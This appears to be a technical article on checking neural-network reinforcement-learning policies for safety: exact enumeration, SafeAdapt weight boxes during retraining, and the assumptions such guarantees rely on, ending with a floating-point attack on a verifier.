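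The other experiment measured how strongly each input affected the network's output. When only bridge 1 was in bad condition, its condition had the greatest influence, as it should. When only bridge 3 was in bad condition, the date had the greatest influence, and the condition of bridge 3 ranked sixth of the seven inputs. The network seems to have learned to respond to the condition of one bridge much more than to that of the others, even though a failure of any of them ends the run.

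In a third experiment, Gross reduced the ten condition levels of bridge 1 to three before passing them to the network, and the failure probability hardly changed. Inspectors might therefore be able to use coarser ratings for that bridge, at least under this policy.

The probabilities are exact for this network in this model, but they don't measure how often real bridges would fail, because Gross made up most of the deterioration rates. All the experiments also use a single random seed, so training again might produce a policy with different faults.

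### What a check costs

The label check runs the network once per safety-critical state, and the reachability check once per reached state. They differ more in the work they do around the network:

| | Label check | Reachability check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the network | one per safety-critical state | one per reached state where the run continues |
| Other work | one label per state-action pair | one record per transition, then the model checker's calculation |
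| Lake without slipping, for the route above | 8 runs, 44 labels | 6 runs, 6 transitions |
| Starting states covered | all | only those given |

This table doesn't include the number of weights, which affects the arithmetic in each run but not the number of states in the environment. A fully connected network needs about one multiplication and one addition per weight to produce its scores, so the eight runs on the lake take fewer than 100,000 operations in total. The bridge network has four hidden layers of 512 units and more than 800,000 weights, roughly 150 times as many as the lake network, so each run takes about 150 times as much arithmetic.

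The program feeds the network one exact state at a time and reads off the highest-scored action, so it never has to analyze the weights. Gross and colleagues can therefore check a trained policy of any architecture without changing it. They contrast this with a method for continuous environments that translates the network into an optimization problem, which restricts the kinds of network it can handle.

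What the reachability check saves by ignoring unreachable states varies enormously:

| Model | States in the full MDP | States under the policy | Transitions in the full MDP | Transitions under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 717 | 717 | 112,821 | 35,045 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 |
| Bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 | 50,915,203 | 227,468 |
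| Platelets | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 20,369,593 | 41,987 |

Fixing the policy leaves one action per state, which is why the number of transitions fell in all four models. The number of states falls only if the policy keeps the system out of large parts of the model. It hardly fell in the collision model, in which an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles. Under the sepsis policy, every state remained reachable because a patient could still end up in any of the groups by chance.

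The size of the chain also depends on the question. Gross needed 27,856 states to find out whether a bridge would fail, but only 5,174 to find out whether one would fall to poor condition. Once a bridge is in poor condition, the second question is answered, so the program can stop following that run.

For the collision model, building the chain took 52 minutes on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, and checking it took another four. This is about three milliseconds per state, and Gross and colleagues identify building the chain as the bottleneck. On a 12 × 12 grid, with nearly three million reachable states, the check failed. So the number of states and transitions limits exact enumeration long before a network of this size does.

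### What a third party needs to recheck the result

An auditor can repeat the label check without trusting whoever trained the policy. They need the weights, the list of states, the labels and the checking code. The code is the easiest part to replace, since an auditor can rewrite the loop in an afternoon. The list of states needs the most care, because if it omits a critical state, the program will still return "yes" and its output won't show the gap. Publishing the rule that generates the list is safer, because the auditor can then regenerate it.

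For a reachability check, the auditor needs the model, the starting states and the property instead of the labels. They also need every table and rule that turns the model's states into network inputs or the network's outputs into actions. In the sepsis study, the model only numbers its states, and a separate table turns each number into the 47 measurements that the network receives. If the table were wrong, the program would check the policy's decisions for the wrong patients. In the bridge study, if the network picks an action that the budget doesn't allow, the simulator uses the first affordable action in a fixed order. The result therefore applies to the network together with this fallback rule, and the same network with another rule would be a different policy. The same is true of the rule that breaks ties between equally high scores.

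When enumeration finds a violation, an auditor can confirm it quickly by running the network once in the state that failed and looking at the chosen action. For a reachability check, the evidence is a path from the start to an unsafe state, and the auditor only has to follow it.

A "yes" takes longer to check, because the auditor has to run the network in every reached state again, but they don't have to trust the original search. Suppose the policy's owner publishes the set of reached states. The auditor checks that the set contains the start state and no unsafe state, and that every possible outcome of the policy's action in each state is also in the set. If so, no run from the start can leave the set, so none can reach an unsafe state.

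A similar method can bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The owner publishes a number between 0 and 1 for every state, with 1 for the unsafe ones. If every other state's number is at least the average of its possible next states' numbers, weighted by their probabilities, then the start state's number is an upper limit on the risk. The auditor can check this condition in one pass over the transitions, without solving any equations.

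Anisimov and colleagues have published their code, and the code for COOL-MC and its case studies is also public. But training code is no substitute for the weights, because a different machine or software library version can produce slightly different weights even with the same random seed. A small difference can change which action scores highest when two scores are close.

If a company does not want to share the network's weights, an auditor could send the eight critical cells of the lake to the company's server and check the actions it returns, but this would not prove that the same network is in use elsewhere. An auditor who has the weights file can compute its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and compare it with the hash of the deployed file. Any change to the weights changes the hash, even if every decision stays the same.

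## Can the certificate hold while the policy keeps learning?

Exact enumeration certifies one set of weights, and the next training update replaces them. Suppose a policy that crosses the lake safely has to learn a second map, with the holes in other places. Anisimov and colleagues retrained ten such policies without any safeguard, and every one of them ended up with an unsafe move in some critical cell of the old map. Their own method, SafeAdapt, avoids this by proving in advance that a whole region of weights is safe and then keeping the training inside it. It has three stages:

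1. List the safe actions of every safety-critical state on the old map.
2. Take the weights of a policy that is safe there, and find a box around them in which every policy is safe.
3. Train on the new map. After each update, move any weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

In a box, each weight has its own interval. A weight of 1.5 with a half-width of 0.2 can take any value from 1.3 to 1.7, regardless of the values of the other weights. The lake network's box has more than 5,000 dimensions, one for each weight, but checking whether a policy lies inside it takes only two comparisons per weight. Anisimov and colleagues call the box a Rashomon set, after the statistical term for a collection of different models that perform a task about equally well.

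Updating a policy can change which states it visits, so a list of visited states could be out of date after the next update. Ordinary supervised learning doesn't have this problem, because a classifier's test images stay the same while it trains. The first stage avoids it by using a list of all the critical states, which depends only on the map. For the standard lake, this list is the table of eight cells and their safe actions.

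### A test on total probability

To find the box, a program has to measure how close a policy is to becoming unsafe. The exact check only returns yes or no for each state, so it doesn't show which small change to the weights would help. Anisimov and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of the safe actions. This total changes smoothly with the weights, and if it is high enough, the greedy action must be safe.

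Suppose a state has M safe actions whose total probability is more than M/(1 + M). Their average probability is then more than 1/(1 + M), so at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(1 + M). The unsafe actions have a total probability of less than 1/(1 + M), so the most probable action is safe.

The threshold for the total probability of safe actions is 0.5 with one safe action, about 0.667 with two, and 0.75 with three. A lower threshold would be unsound. For example, if three safe actions have a probability of 0.24 each and an unsafe one has 0.28, the safe total is 0.72, but the greedy policy takes the unsafe action.

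The test is not complete. In the earlier example at (1,2), the network gave the two safe moves, down and up, probabilities of 0.50 and 0.09. Their total of 0.59 is below 0.667, so the test is inconclusive, even though the greedy move, down, is safe. In a cell with three safe moves out of four, a total above 0.75 proves that the greedy move is safe, and a total below 0.5 proves that it is unsafe. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the greedy move could be safe or unsafe.

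The program can narrow this gap by dividing all the scores by a small positive number, called the temperature, before it applies softmax. This gives the highest-scoring action more of the probability without changing which action that is. At a temperature of 0.25, the safe total at (1,2) rises from 0.59 to 0.83, and the test passes. Anisimov and colleagues adjust the temperature until the original policy passes. An extremely low temperature would defeat the purpose, because the total would jump almost directly between 0 and 1, like the exact check's yes or no.

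Below the threshold, a rise in the total probability of the safe actions doesn't always make the policy safer. Anisimov and colleagues give an example with two safe actions and one unsafe action. At first the safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and the unsafe one has 0.40, so the greedy choice is safe. After an update, the safe actions have 0.38 and 0.23 and the unsafe one has 0.39. The safe total has risen from 0.60 to 0.61, but it is now spread more evenly across the two safe actions, so the greedy choice is unsafe. The method therefore requires the total to stay above the threshold, not just to increase.

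SafeAdapt uses a single threshold for the whole map, set by the state with the most safe actions. On the lake this threshold is 0.75, and the total at each of the eight critical cells must exceed it. This is stricter than necessary at (1,2), where 0.667 would be enough.

### Checking every set of weights at once

The test has to hold for all of the infinitely many sets of weights in the box. Interval bound propagation (IBP) covers them in one calculation. It replaces each weight with its interval and passes the intervals through the network's layers to compute a lower and an upper bound on each action's score.

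Consider a network with a single layer. Only the player's cell has a nonzero input, so for each action all the weights but one are multiplied by zero. The score is that one weight plus a bias, a number that the layer adds whatever the input is. Suppose that in some cell the safe action scores 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 and the unsafe action scores 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, and that each of these four numbers may move up or down by *a*. The safe score is then at least 2 − 2a, and the unsafe score is at most 1 + 2a. They stay in order throughout the box if

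2 − 2a > 1 + 2a, that is, if a < 0.25

With a = 0.2, the worst case is 1.6 against 1.4. If an update would lower the safe action's weight from 1.5 to 0.9, clipping stops it at 1.3.

The bounds are exact here because all four numbers can take their worst values at the same time. Adding a layer changes this. Suppose that both scores depend on a hidden unit with value *h* = 1, which comes from a single weight. The safe score is *v* × *h* with *v* = 2, the unsafe score is *u* × *h* with *u* = 1, and *h*, *v* and *u* may each move by *a*. As long as *h* is positive, the safe action wins whenever *v* is greater than *u*, so every policy in the box is safe if *a* is below 0.5. IBP, however, bounds the two scores separately. It combines the lowest *h* with the safe score and the highest *h* with the unsafe one:

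(2 − a)(1 − a) > (1 + a)(1 + a), that is, a < 0.2

No network can have two values of *h* at once, so this worst case never occurs. IBP is still sound, but in this example the half-width it certifies is less than half the true one.

Between layers, most networks apply a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such functions never decrease as their input increases, so the program can apply them to both ends of the interval.

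The gap between the bounds and the true values tends to grow with each layer. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, point out that intervals in the early layers contribute most to the spread of the final scores. They expect the early layers of a deep network to get intervals so narrow that those layers are practically frozen and only the last ones can still learn. IBP is fast, however, since computing the bounds takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary run of the network. Anisimov and colleagues note that tighter methods could replace IBP but would need more computation.

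### Making the box larger

A box that contained only the original weights would be perfectly safe and would rule out any learning. The program therefore looks for the largest box it can certify, using a search procedure from Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues. In SafeAdapt, it tries to maximize

log α₁ + log α₂ + … + log α_p

where *p* is the number of weights and α_i is the half-width for weight *i*. The sum grows with the volume of the box, and it falls without limit if any interval shrinks to nothing. The search is subject to one condition, which is that the IBP lower bound on the safe total stays above the threshold in every critical state.

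The program turns the condition into a penalty and alternates between two steps. One step adjusts the half-widths to enlarge the box, taking the current penalty into account. The other raises the penalty if the box breaks the condition and lowers it if there is room to spare. This search can end with a box that is slightly too large, so the program saves boxes along the way and checks them separately. Anisimov and colleagues use the last one that passes an exact criterion: in every critical state, the lower bound of some safe action's score must be above the upper bounds of all the unsafe actions' scores. This check ensures that the chosen box is safe even if the search works poorly, though the box may then be small.

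A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In the single-layer example, the scores stay in order as long as the four half-widths add up to less than 1, and the box's volume is greatest when all four approach 0.25. Half-widths of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 are also safe. This box has less than a sixth of that volume, but it is better if the new task mainly requires changing the first weight.

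Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran into this problem with image classifiers. The boxes kept growing during the search, but the ones that left the most room for learning a second task had appeared early. The program kept widening the intervals of weights that hardly mattered but left the decisive weights almost fixed. They therefore stopped the search early and saved several boxes, so that training could use whichever best suited the new task.

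Steering the search also raised accuracy in one test, where a classifier learned to recognize handwritten digits two at a time. With an ordinary box, its accuracy on the second pair was 0.20. When the program had some data from the second task in advance, it could freeze 82.5% of the weights and leave the room for change to those the new task needed. Accuracy then averaged 0.73, though it varied a lot between repetitions. Without such data, the best average was 0.39. An engineer who knows roughly what the policy will have to learn next can therefore let it learn much more under the same guarantee.

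Their guarantee for classifiers concerns average accuracy, which they can measure only on a sample of images, so a statement about new images needs a confidence level. For the lake, SafeAdapt uses the complete list of critical states instead of a sample, and the worst state on that list instead of the average. The result is deterministic because there is no sampling error.

### What the theorem guarantees

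Anisimov and colleagues prove that every policy in the box takes a safe action in every critical state of the old map. They assume that there are finitely many states, each critical state has a safe action, the original policy passes the test, and the deployed policy is greedy. For any weights in the box, IBP guarantees that the safe total exceeds the threshold in each critical state, so the most probable action there is safe. Clipping returns the weights to the box after every update, so the same holds for every version of the policy that training produces.

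This argument does not depend on the new task. Even if the reward were badly designed, the data misleading, or the updates far too large, the greedy policy would still never step into a hole on the old map.

The theorem guarantees that if an engineer stops training after any update and returns the greedy policy to the old map, the policy will commit no violations there. It doesn't cover training itself, when the learner explores the new map with random actions and would still need a shield.

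### Retraining on a new layout

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on the 4 × 4 lake and on Poisoned Apple, the 5 × 5 grid with good and poisoned apples. In each environment, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a policy on one layout and then retrain it on another, with ten random seeds. They compared four policies. "Source" is the original policy without retraining, and "UnsafeAdapt" is the result of ordinary retraining. "EWC" is retrained with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights, more heavily for those that mattered more on the old task. The fourth is SafeAdapt.

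Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the natural comparison because it is also designed to keep the weights near their old values. But it only penalizes moving them, and a large enough reward on the new task can outweigh the penalty.

The table gives averages over the ten seeds. The critical-state rate is the critical-state safety rate from the label check, and the trajectory rate is the share of runs without an unsafe action.

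| Environment and policy | Critical-state rate, old layout | Trajectory rate, old layout | Reward, old layout | Reward, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake: Source | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Lake: UnsafeAdapt | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Lake: EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Lake: SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Apple: Source | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Apple: UnsafeAdapt | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
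| Apple: EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Apple: SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

On the lake, all three retraining methods learned the new map perfectly, so they differ only in their results on the old one. Ordinary retraining had a rate of 0.88, which corresponds to seven safe cells out of eight. The standard deviation was zero, so retraining spoiled one cell in each of the ten repetitions. In nine of them, that cell sent the player into a hole. In the tenth, the player didn't fall in but never reached the goal. That policy would have passed a test run as safe, although it too had a faulty cell.

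In Poisoned Apple, test runs missed every fault that ordinary retraining or EWC caused. The critical-state rate had a standard deviation of 0.11 for both methods, so the faults were unevenly spread, with some policies well below 93%. Anyone comparing the methods by their trajectories alone would have concluded that SafeAdapt offered no benefit here, since it also earned the same rewards as UnsafeAdapt.

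SafeAdapt retained safety much better than skill. Its policies still reached the goal on the old lake in nine out of ten repetitions, but on the old apple layout the reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91, as low as after ordinary retraining. The theorem allows this because a player that avoids every poisoned apple is safe even if it leaves a good one behind.

The task is also easier on the lake than in Poisoned Apple. On the lake, the network's input includes a label for the current map, so the policy can learn different moves for the same cell on the old and new maps. If the label is 0 on the old map, the weights applied to it have no effect there, and training can change them without invalidating the certificate. In Poisoned Apple, the input is only the grid, so what the network learns about one layout can more easily change its behavior on the other.

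### Larger lakes

Anisimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same network and training settings on a second family of lakes that had 16, 36 and 64 cells.

| Map | Critical-state rate, UnsafeAdapt | Critical-state rate, EWC | Critical-state rate, SafeAdapt | SafeAdapt's reward, old map | SafeAdapt's reward, new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
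| 6 × 6 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Ordinary retraining did much more damage on these maps than on the standard one. It left about half of the critical cells unsafe, and the player fell into a hole on the old map every time. EWC kept more of the critical cells safe as the maps grew, but this hardly helped, because a single unsafe cell on the route is enough to make the player fall. Its trajectory rate was 0.30 on the smallest map and about 0.1 on the other two.

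SafeAdapt's critical-state rate is 1.00 throughout, as it must be if the proof is right. Reward on the new map is more informative because it shows whether the box still contained a good policy. On the 8 × 8 map it fell to 0.88, while both other methods reached 1.00. The constraint had therefore begun to reduce reward at 64 cells, though it is hard to say by how much. An average of 0.88 can't come from ten runs that each score 0 or 1, but it matches seven successes out of eight, so the lower reward on the largest map may be due to a single failed run.

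Anisimov and colleagues leave the size of the certified region to future work, so these experiments don't show how quickly the box shrinks as the map grows. A larger map adds critical states, and each one adds a condition that the same weights must satisfy. A larger network might have more room to satisfy them all, but it would also loosen IBP's bounds.

### Where the safe policy came from

SafeAdapt can only preserve safety that the original policy already has. If the original policy fails the test, no box exists and the program stops. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't guarantee that a policy will pass, because a player who has learned a good route may never have visited some of the critical cells.

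Anisimov and colleagues therefore added a step before computing the box. After ordinary training on the old layout, they fine-tuned the network on all the critical states, raising the scores of the safe actions until the critical-state rate was exactly 1. On the lake this could take up to 3,000 passes over the data. They also required that the policy still reach the goal. The table's perfect scores for "Source" are therefore a condition of the experiment, not a result of reinforcement learning.

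This makes the comparison with EWC a little uneven. SafeAdapt used the list of safe actions during retraining, through the box, while EWC calculated which weights were important from the states in the source training data. Anisimov and colleagues report only one penalty strength for EWC. A stronger penalty might have preserved more safety, though still without a proof. A stronger baseline would have used the same list, for example by repeating the safety fine-tuning after the policy had learned the new map and then running the exact check.

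### The new map is not covered

The labels in the list belong to the old layout, so the proof doesn't cover holes or poisoned apples in new places. For example, the original apple policy is at the centre of the box, so it is certified for the old layout, but it earned −0.04 on the new one. The retrained policies earned 0.96, which is exactly 1 more, and the penalty for a poisoned apple is 1. The certified policy therefore appears to have collected one poisoned apple on every run of the new layout.

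To cover both layouts, an engineer can run the label check on the new one after training. If the policy passes, the program can compute a second box around the current weights and keep only the overlap of the two boxes. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do this for a series of tasks. If the first box allows a weight to lie between 1.3 and 1.7 and the second allows 1.45 to 1.85, the overlap runs from 1.45 to 1.7. It can't be empty, because the current weights lie in both boxes, but it can only get smaller with each new task.

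The program can regain some room by recomputing the old task's box around the current weights. For classifiers, this requires keeping some of the old data, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that keeping enough of it considerably improved accuracy in the harder digit tests. For the lake, the complete data is a list of eight cells, which takes almost no memory to store. The amount of room gained depends on where training has moved the weights. In the single-layer example, a policy pushed to the worst corner of the box has scores of 1.6 and 1.4 instead of 2 and 1, and a new box around it could have half-widths of only 0.05.

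Two layouts may also be incompatible. If the network has no label to tell them apart, and the only safe action in some state on the old layout is unsafe in the same state on the new one, then no policy can be safe on both, however large the box is.

In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli introduce a more recent method, CertAlign, which restricts training to weights for which the policy provably retains its behaviour on the old task, not only its safety. In tests on Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander, it was the only method that preserved the old behaviour both in the proof and in practice. This would address the lost reward in Poisoned Apple. It presumably leaves less freedom to learn the new task, because a policy can be safe in many ways, while CertAlign requires it to stay much closer to its old behaviour. They report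 that the policies could still learn and describe the remaining flexibility as "non-trivial".

### Is the box worth computing?

A simpler alternative on a small map is to run the exact check after every update and undo any update that fails. On the lake this adds eight runs of the network per update, while each update in the experiments already processed 64 recorded steps. The check is also complete, so it would accept safe policies that lie outside the box. But training may get stuck if update after update fails, whereas clipping keeps the part of each change that fits in the box. Anisimov and colleagues did not include this alternative in their comparison, and it may well be just as good for an environment of this size.

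The box also takes time to compute. For two tasks from their digit test, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the whole procedure took about 43 seconds, including 13 seconds for the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

The box is easier to justify when the people who retrain the policy can't run the check, perhaps because they don't have the old map or its labels. The original developer could give them the weights with a lower and upper limit for each one. They could then train as they liked within those limits, and anyone could confirm the result by comparing the new weights with the limits, without running the network. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues see a use for this in medicine, where US Food and Drug Administration guidelines allow developers to plan model updates in advance if they can show that the updates will be safe.

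## Which assumptions does the guarantee need?

A safety proof for one policy, or for a whole box of them, rests on assumptions it cannot verify, such as a correct map. Anisimov and colleagues list four in their theorem: finitely many states and actions, a safe action in every critical state, a source policy that already passes, and greedy deployment. The certificate also depends on several assumptions that the theorem doesn't list, such as correct labels and a network that receives the player's true position.

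### States, safe actions and a safe starting point

A program can check every safety-critical state only if there are finitely many. On the lake, an engineer can confirm this by counting cells. This is harder to confirm for a system that only looks discrete. Suppose the software of a real vehicle rounds its position and speed down to whole numbers before passing them to the network. The network then has only 20 possible inputs, and a program can check them all. But a vehicle at position 2.9 with speed 2.9 is recorded as x = 2 with v = 2. In the model, braking takes it to cell 3, where it stops, but the real vehicle rolls to 4.8 and then to 5.7, and crashes. A label for a rounded state is correct only if it holds for every real situation that rounds to that state.

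Every critical state also needs at least one safe action. A program can check this by looking for empty safe action sets, and if it finds one, no policy can pass. This assumption excludes states from which failure is unavoidable, as Anisimov and colleagues write, but only if the labels account for enough future steps. One-step labels don't exclude x = 2 with v = 3, where the vehicle can't avoid failure, so the engineer needs the labels based on the largest safe set.

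Only SafeAdapt needs a source policy that already passes. Its test on total probability is incomplete, so this sounds like a stronger demand than being safe. Lowering the temperature removes most of the difference, however. Let *g* be the gap between the top score and the highest score of any unsafe action, *N* the number of unsafe actions in the state, and *M* the largest number of safe actions in any critical state. At temperature τ, the ratio of the total unsafe probability to the total safe probability is at most N × e^(−g/τ). The test requires a ratio below 1/M, and this is certain if

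τ < g / ln(M × N)

when M × N is more than 1. In the earlier example at (1,2), *g* is 0.4, *N* is 2 and *M* is 3, so any temperature below about 0.22 is enough. A policy that passes the exact check with a positive gap in every critical state therefore passes this test too at some temperature, although a very low one makes it harder to find a useful box.

### Greedy deployment

PPO, the algorithm used in the SafeAdapt experiments, samples actions at random during training. Anyone who reuses the training loop in deployment therefore runs an uncertified policy.

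*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) measured what difference this makes. The paper used PPO to train one policy for each of three small games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a road full of traffic, and the run ends when it reaches the other side or a car hits it. In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall from above. In Avoidance, an agent tries not to collide with two moving obstacles on a grid.

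Two Markov chains were built for each policy. The greedy chain follows only the highest-scored action in each state. The sampled chain follows every action with a nonzero probability and weights the action's outcomes by that probability. In the running example, the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, so "up" adds 0.06 to the probability of moving there. Storm, the model checker that COOL-MC also uses, then calculated the probability of each event.

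| Game and event | Probability, greedy | Probability, sampled | States, greedy | States, sampled | Seconds, greedy | Seconds, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the other side | 0.7 | 0.7 | 123 | 496 | 2.5 | 11 |
| Freeway: returns to the start after entering the road | 1.0 | 1.0 | 21 | 272 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8,192 | 40,960 | 146 | 1,313 |
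| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 625 | 15,625 | 1.5 | 1,325 |

The greedy climber's chance of collision is zero to the one decimal place reported, while the sampled climber is certain to collide eventually. The policy still performed reasonably well, climbing about 76 levels per run on average near the end of training. The sampled climber is certain to collide because there is no time limit. Even a small risk adds up to certainty if the chance of a collision within the next *k* steps never falls below some fixed positive value.

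A certificate of zero risk fails well before that point. If the policy has any chance of reaching a state and any chance of taking an unsafe action there, the risk for the whole run is above zero. The softmax function makes this unavoidable because *e* raised to any power is positive, so every action gets some probability. In all three games, the sampled policy could reach exactly as many states as the full model contains. Training can make an unsafe action extremely unlikely but can't reduce its probability to zero. To certify a sampled policy, an engineer would have to remove the unsafe actions before sampling, which amounts to adding a shield.

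In the other two games, sampling made no visible difference. In Avoidance, the state counts suggest that the greedy agent never leaves its starting cell, since a 5 × 5 grid has 25² = 625 ways to place two obstacles and 25³ = 15,625 ways to place two obstacles and an agent. Moving at random is apparently no safer than staying in that cell.

The sampled chain took between four and nearly 900 times as long as the greedy one. Storm needed at most two seconds for the full model without a policy, but this gives only the best or worst probability that any policy could achieve. Checking only the greedy chain saves time, but its result can be badly wrong as an estimate for the sampled policy, as it is in Crazy Climber.

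To check that the policy is deterministic, an engineer should read the code that turns its scores into actions. Running the policy repeatedly in one state can show that it samples, but getting the same action every time doesn't prove that it is deterministic, because a rare action may not have come up yet.

### Correct labels

The label check compares the policy's choices with the labels, so a wrong label can make the check pass an unsafe policy. Suppose the engineer swaps rows and columns when entering the holes of the lake. The program then places holes at (1,1), (3,1), (3,2) and (0,3), but only the first is a real hole. The labels still mark the four moves into (1,1) as unsafe, but they miss the other five unsafe moves. A policy that steps right from (1,2) into a real hole could pass the check in every state.

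The opposite error, marking a safe move as unsafe, can't make an unsafe policy pass. But two such errors at (1,2) would leave that cell with no safe action, so no policy could pass.

Generating the labels from a rule avoids typing errors in individual labels, but an error in the rule is repeated wherever the rule applies. The rule for the lake marks only moves towards an adjacent hole. This is correct on ordinary ice but incomplete on slippery ice, where a player who tries to move past a hole can slide into it.

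On ice that isn't slippery, an engineer can settle every label with 44 trials, one for each move from each of the 11 frozen cells. If outcomes are random, a fall proves that a "safe" label is wrong, but no number of trials without a fall proves it right, so the engineer has to read the environment's code or know its physics. Recognizing a violation after it happens takes much less knowledge. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) assumes only that somebody can tell when a car has crashed, and uses a simulator to find out which actions lead to a crash.

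Anisimov and colleagues also propose deriving the labels from a shield computed by a program. This would remove the hand-written rule and let the labels reflect outcomes several steps ahead, but their correctness would then depend on the model used to compute the shield.

### A complete model that stays correct

The model must include every outcome that an action can have in the real environment. In the vehicle's model, braking always lowers the speed by 1. Suppose the brakes sometimes fail to grip and the speed stays the same. Because this could happen several times in a row, no moving vehicle is certain to stop before cell 5. Of the 16 states that had seemed safe, the algorithm for the largest safe set would now remove the 11 in which the vehicle is moving and leave only the five with v = 0. This one missing outcome would therefore invalidate the certificate of any policy that ever starts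 the vehicle moving.

This result holds however often the failure occurs. The usual check is to record real transitions and compare them with the model's list. A single unlisted transition shows that the model is incomplete. If a long record contains none, unlisted transitions are probably rare, but they may still occur.

When several models are plausible, the engineer can combine them by allowing every outcome that any of them allows. A policy that is safe in the combined model is safe in each original model, but the safe set may become very small. Marzari and colleagues treat this as an open problem for larger systems. Most verification methods assume accurate dynamics, and it is unclear whether a guarantee should cover the policy alone, the policy with one environment, or the policy with a set of possible environments.

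A correct model can also go out of date. If a new hole opens in the lake, the network doesn't change and the old certificate still looks valid. An engineer can record which version of the map the certificate covers and repeat the check whenever the map changes. The engineer can also allow for a change in advance. For example, if the ice at (0,2) might break later, the engineer can treat that cell as a hole from the start. Down is then the only safe move from (1,2), because moving up is ruled out, but every other critical cell keeps at least two safe moves.

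### What the policy sees and remembers

The check gives the network the player's exact cell and assumes that the deployed network receives it too. Suppose the player is at (1,2), between two holes, but the position sensor reports (0,2). The network then makes the move it learned for (0,2). The label check never ran the network on that cell, because it touches no hole, so the move could be to the right. That is safe from (0,2) but ends in a hole from (1,2).

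A stricter check can allow for sensor errors. For each reading, the engineer lists all the cells in which the player might really be, and the chosen move must be safe in every one of them. But this may be impossible. Suppose that the sensor can be off by one cell in any of the four directions. When it reports (2,1), the player may be in any of four cells:

| True cell | Unsafe move |
|---|---|
| (2,1) | up |
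| (2,0) | down |
| (2,2) | right |
| (3,1) | left |

Any move the policy makes is unsafe in one of the four, so a policy that chooses moves from the current reading alone can't be certified with this sensor, however long it trains.

Wu and colleagues address a version of this problem in which the policy sees images that an attacker can alter slightly. They point out that safety is a property of the true state, such as the distance to the car ahead, and can't be sensibly defined for raw pixels. They therefore split the policy into two networks, one that estimates the state from the image and one that chooses an action from this estimate. Their algorithm first computes bounds on the estimates the attacker could cause. It then finds every action the second network might choose within those bounds, and uses a simulator to examine the possible futures over a fixed number of steps. This gives a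 disturbance size below which no unsafe state can occur within that period. Training the first network requires the true state, which a simulator can usually provide.

The label check also assumes that the policy has no memory. A policy with memory might go down on its first visit to (1,2) and left on its second, so running it once in that cell would miss the fault. Gross and Spieker state that their method also needs a policy whose action depends only on the current state.

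A small memory is manageable because an engineer can make it part of the state. If the policy remembers the player's previous cell, the program has to check at most 11 × 11 = 121 pairs of cells. Recurrent networks are much harder to check because they carry a list of numbers from one step to the next, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the list. Marzari and colleagues describe the verification problem as whether any memory that a real run could produce leads to an unsafe action. Existing methods usually check a larger set that also contains impossible memories, so they may report faults that could never occur. But memory is most useful when the sensor is poor, since earlier readings could help the player work out which of the four cells it is in.

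### Ties

The exact check assumes that no two actions tie for the highest score. If down and right both score 2.1 at (1,2), the outcome depends on the rule for breaking ties. With the actions in the order left, down, right, up, a program that takes the first of the highest scores moves down, and one that takes the last moves right into a hole. A tie between two safe actions is harmless, so the check should require only that the best safe action score strictly higher than every unsafe one.

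Exact ties are rare among 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits, but compressing the network to make it faster makes ties more likely. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format for AI hardware, the numbers between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart, so 2.095 and 2.100 both become 2.09375. A policy can therefore pass the check on the training computer but have a tie on the smaller device that runs it.

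### Rounding errors and the deployed program

Even without compression, two machines can compute different scores from the same weights. A computer rounds after almost every operation, so the order of operations matters. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format has no room for the last digit. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Processors and software libraries add in different orders, often to save time.

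Many verifiers ignore this and reason about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that somebody can exploit the difference. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that proves that no small change to an image alters a network's answer. The attack had three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier only just certifies it.
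2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. Add tiny random changes, about two ten-millionths of the brightness range, until rounding errors produce the wrong answer.

They tried this on 32 images from each of two collections, with five ways of running the same network. In 82 of the 320 cases they found an image that MIPVerify had ruled out. The fastest but least accurate way of running the network accounted for 32 of the 82.

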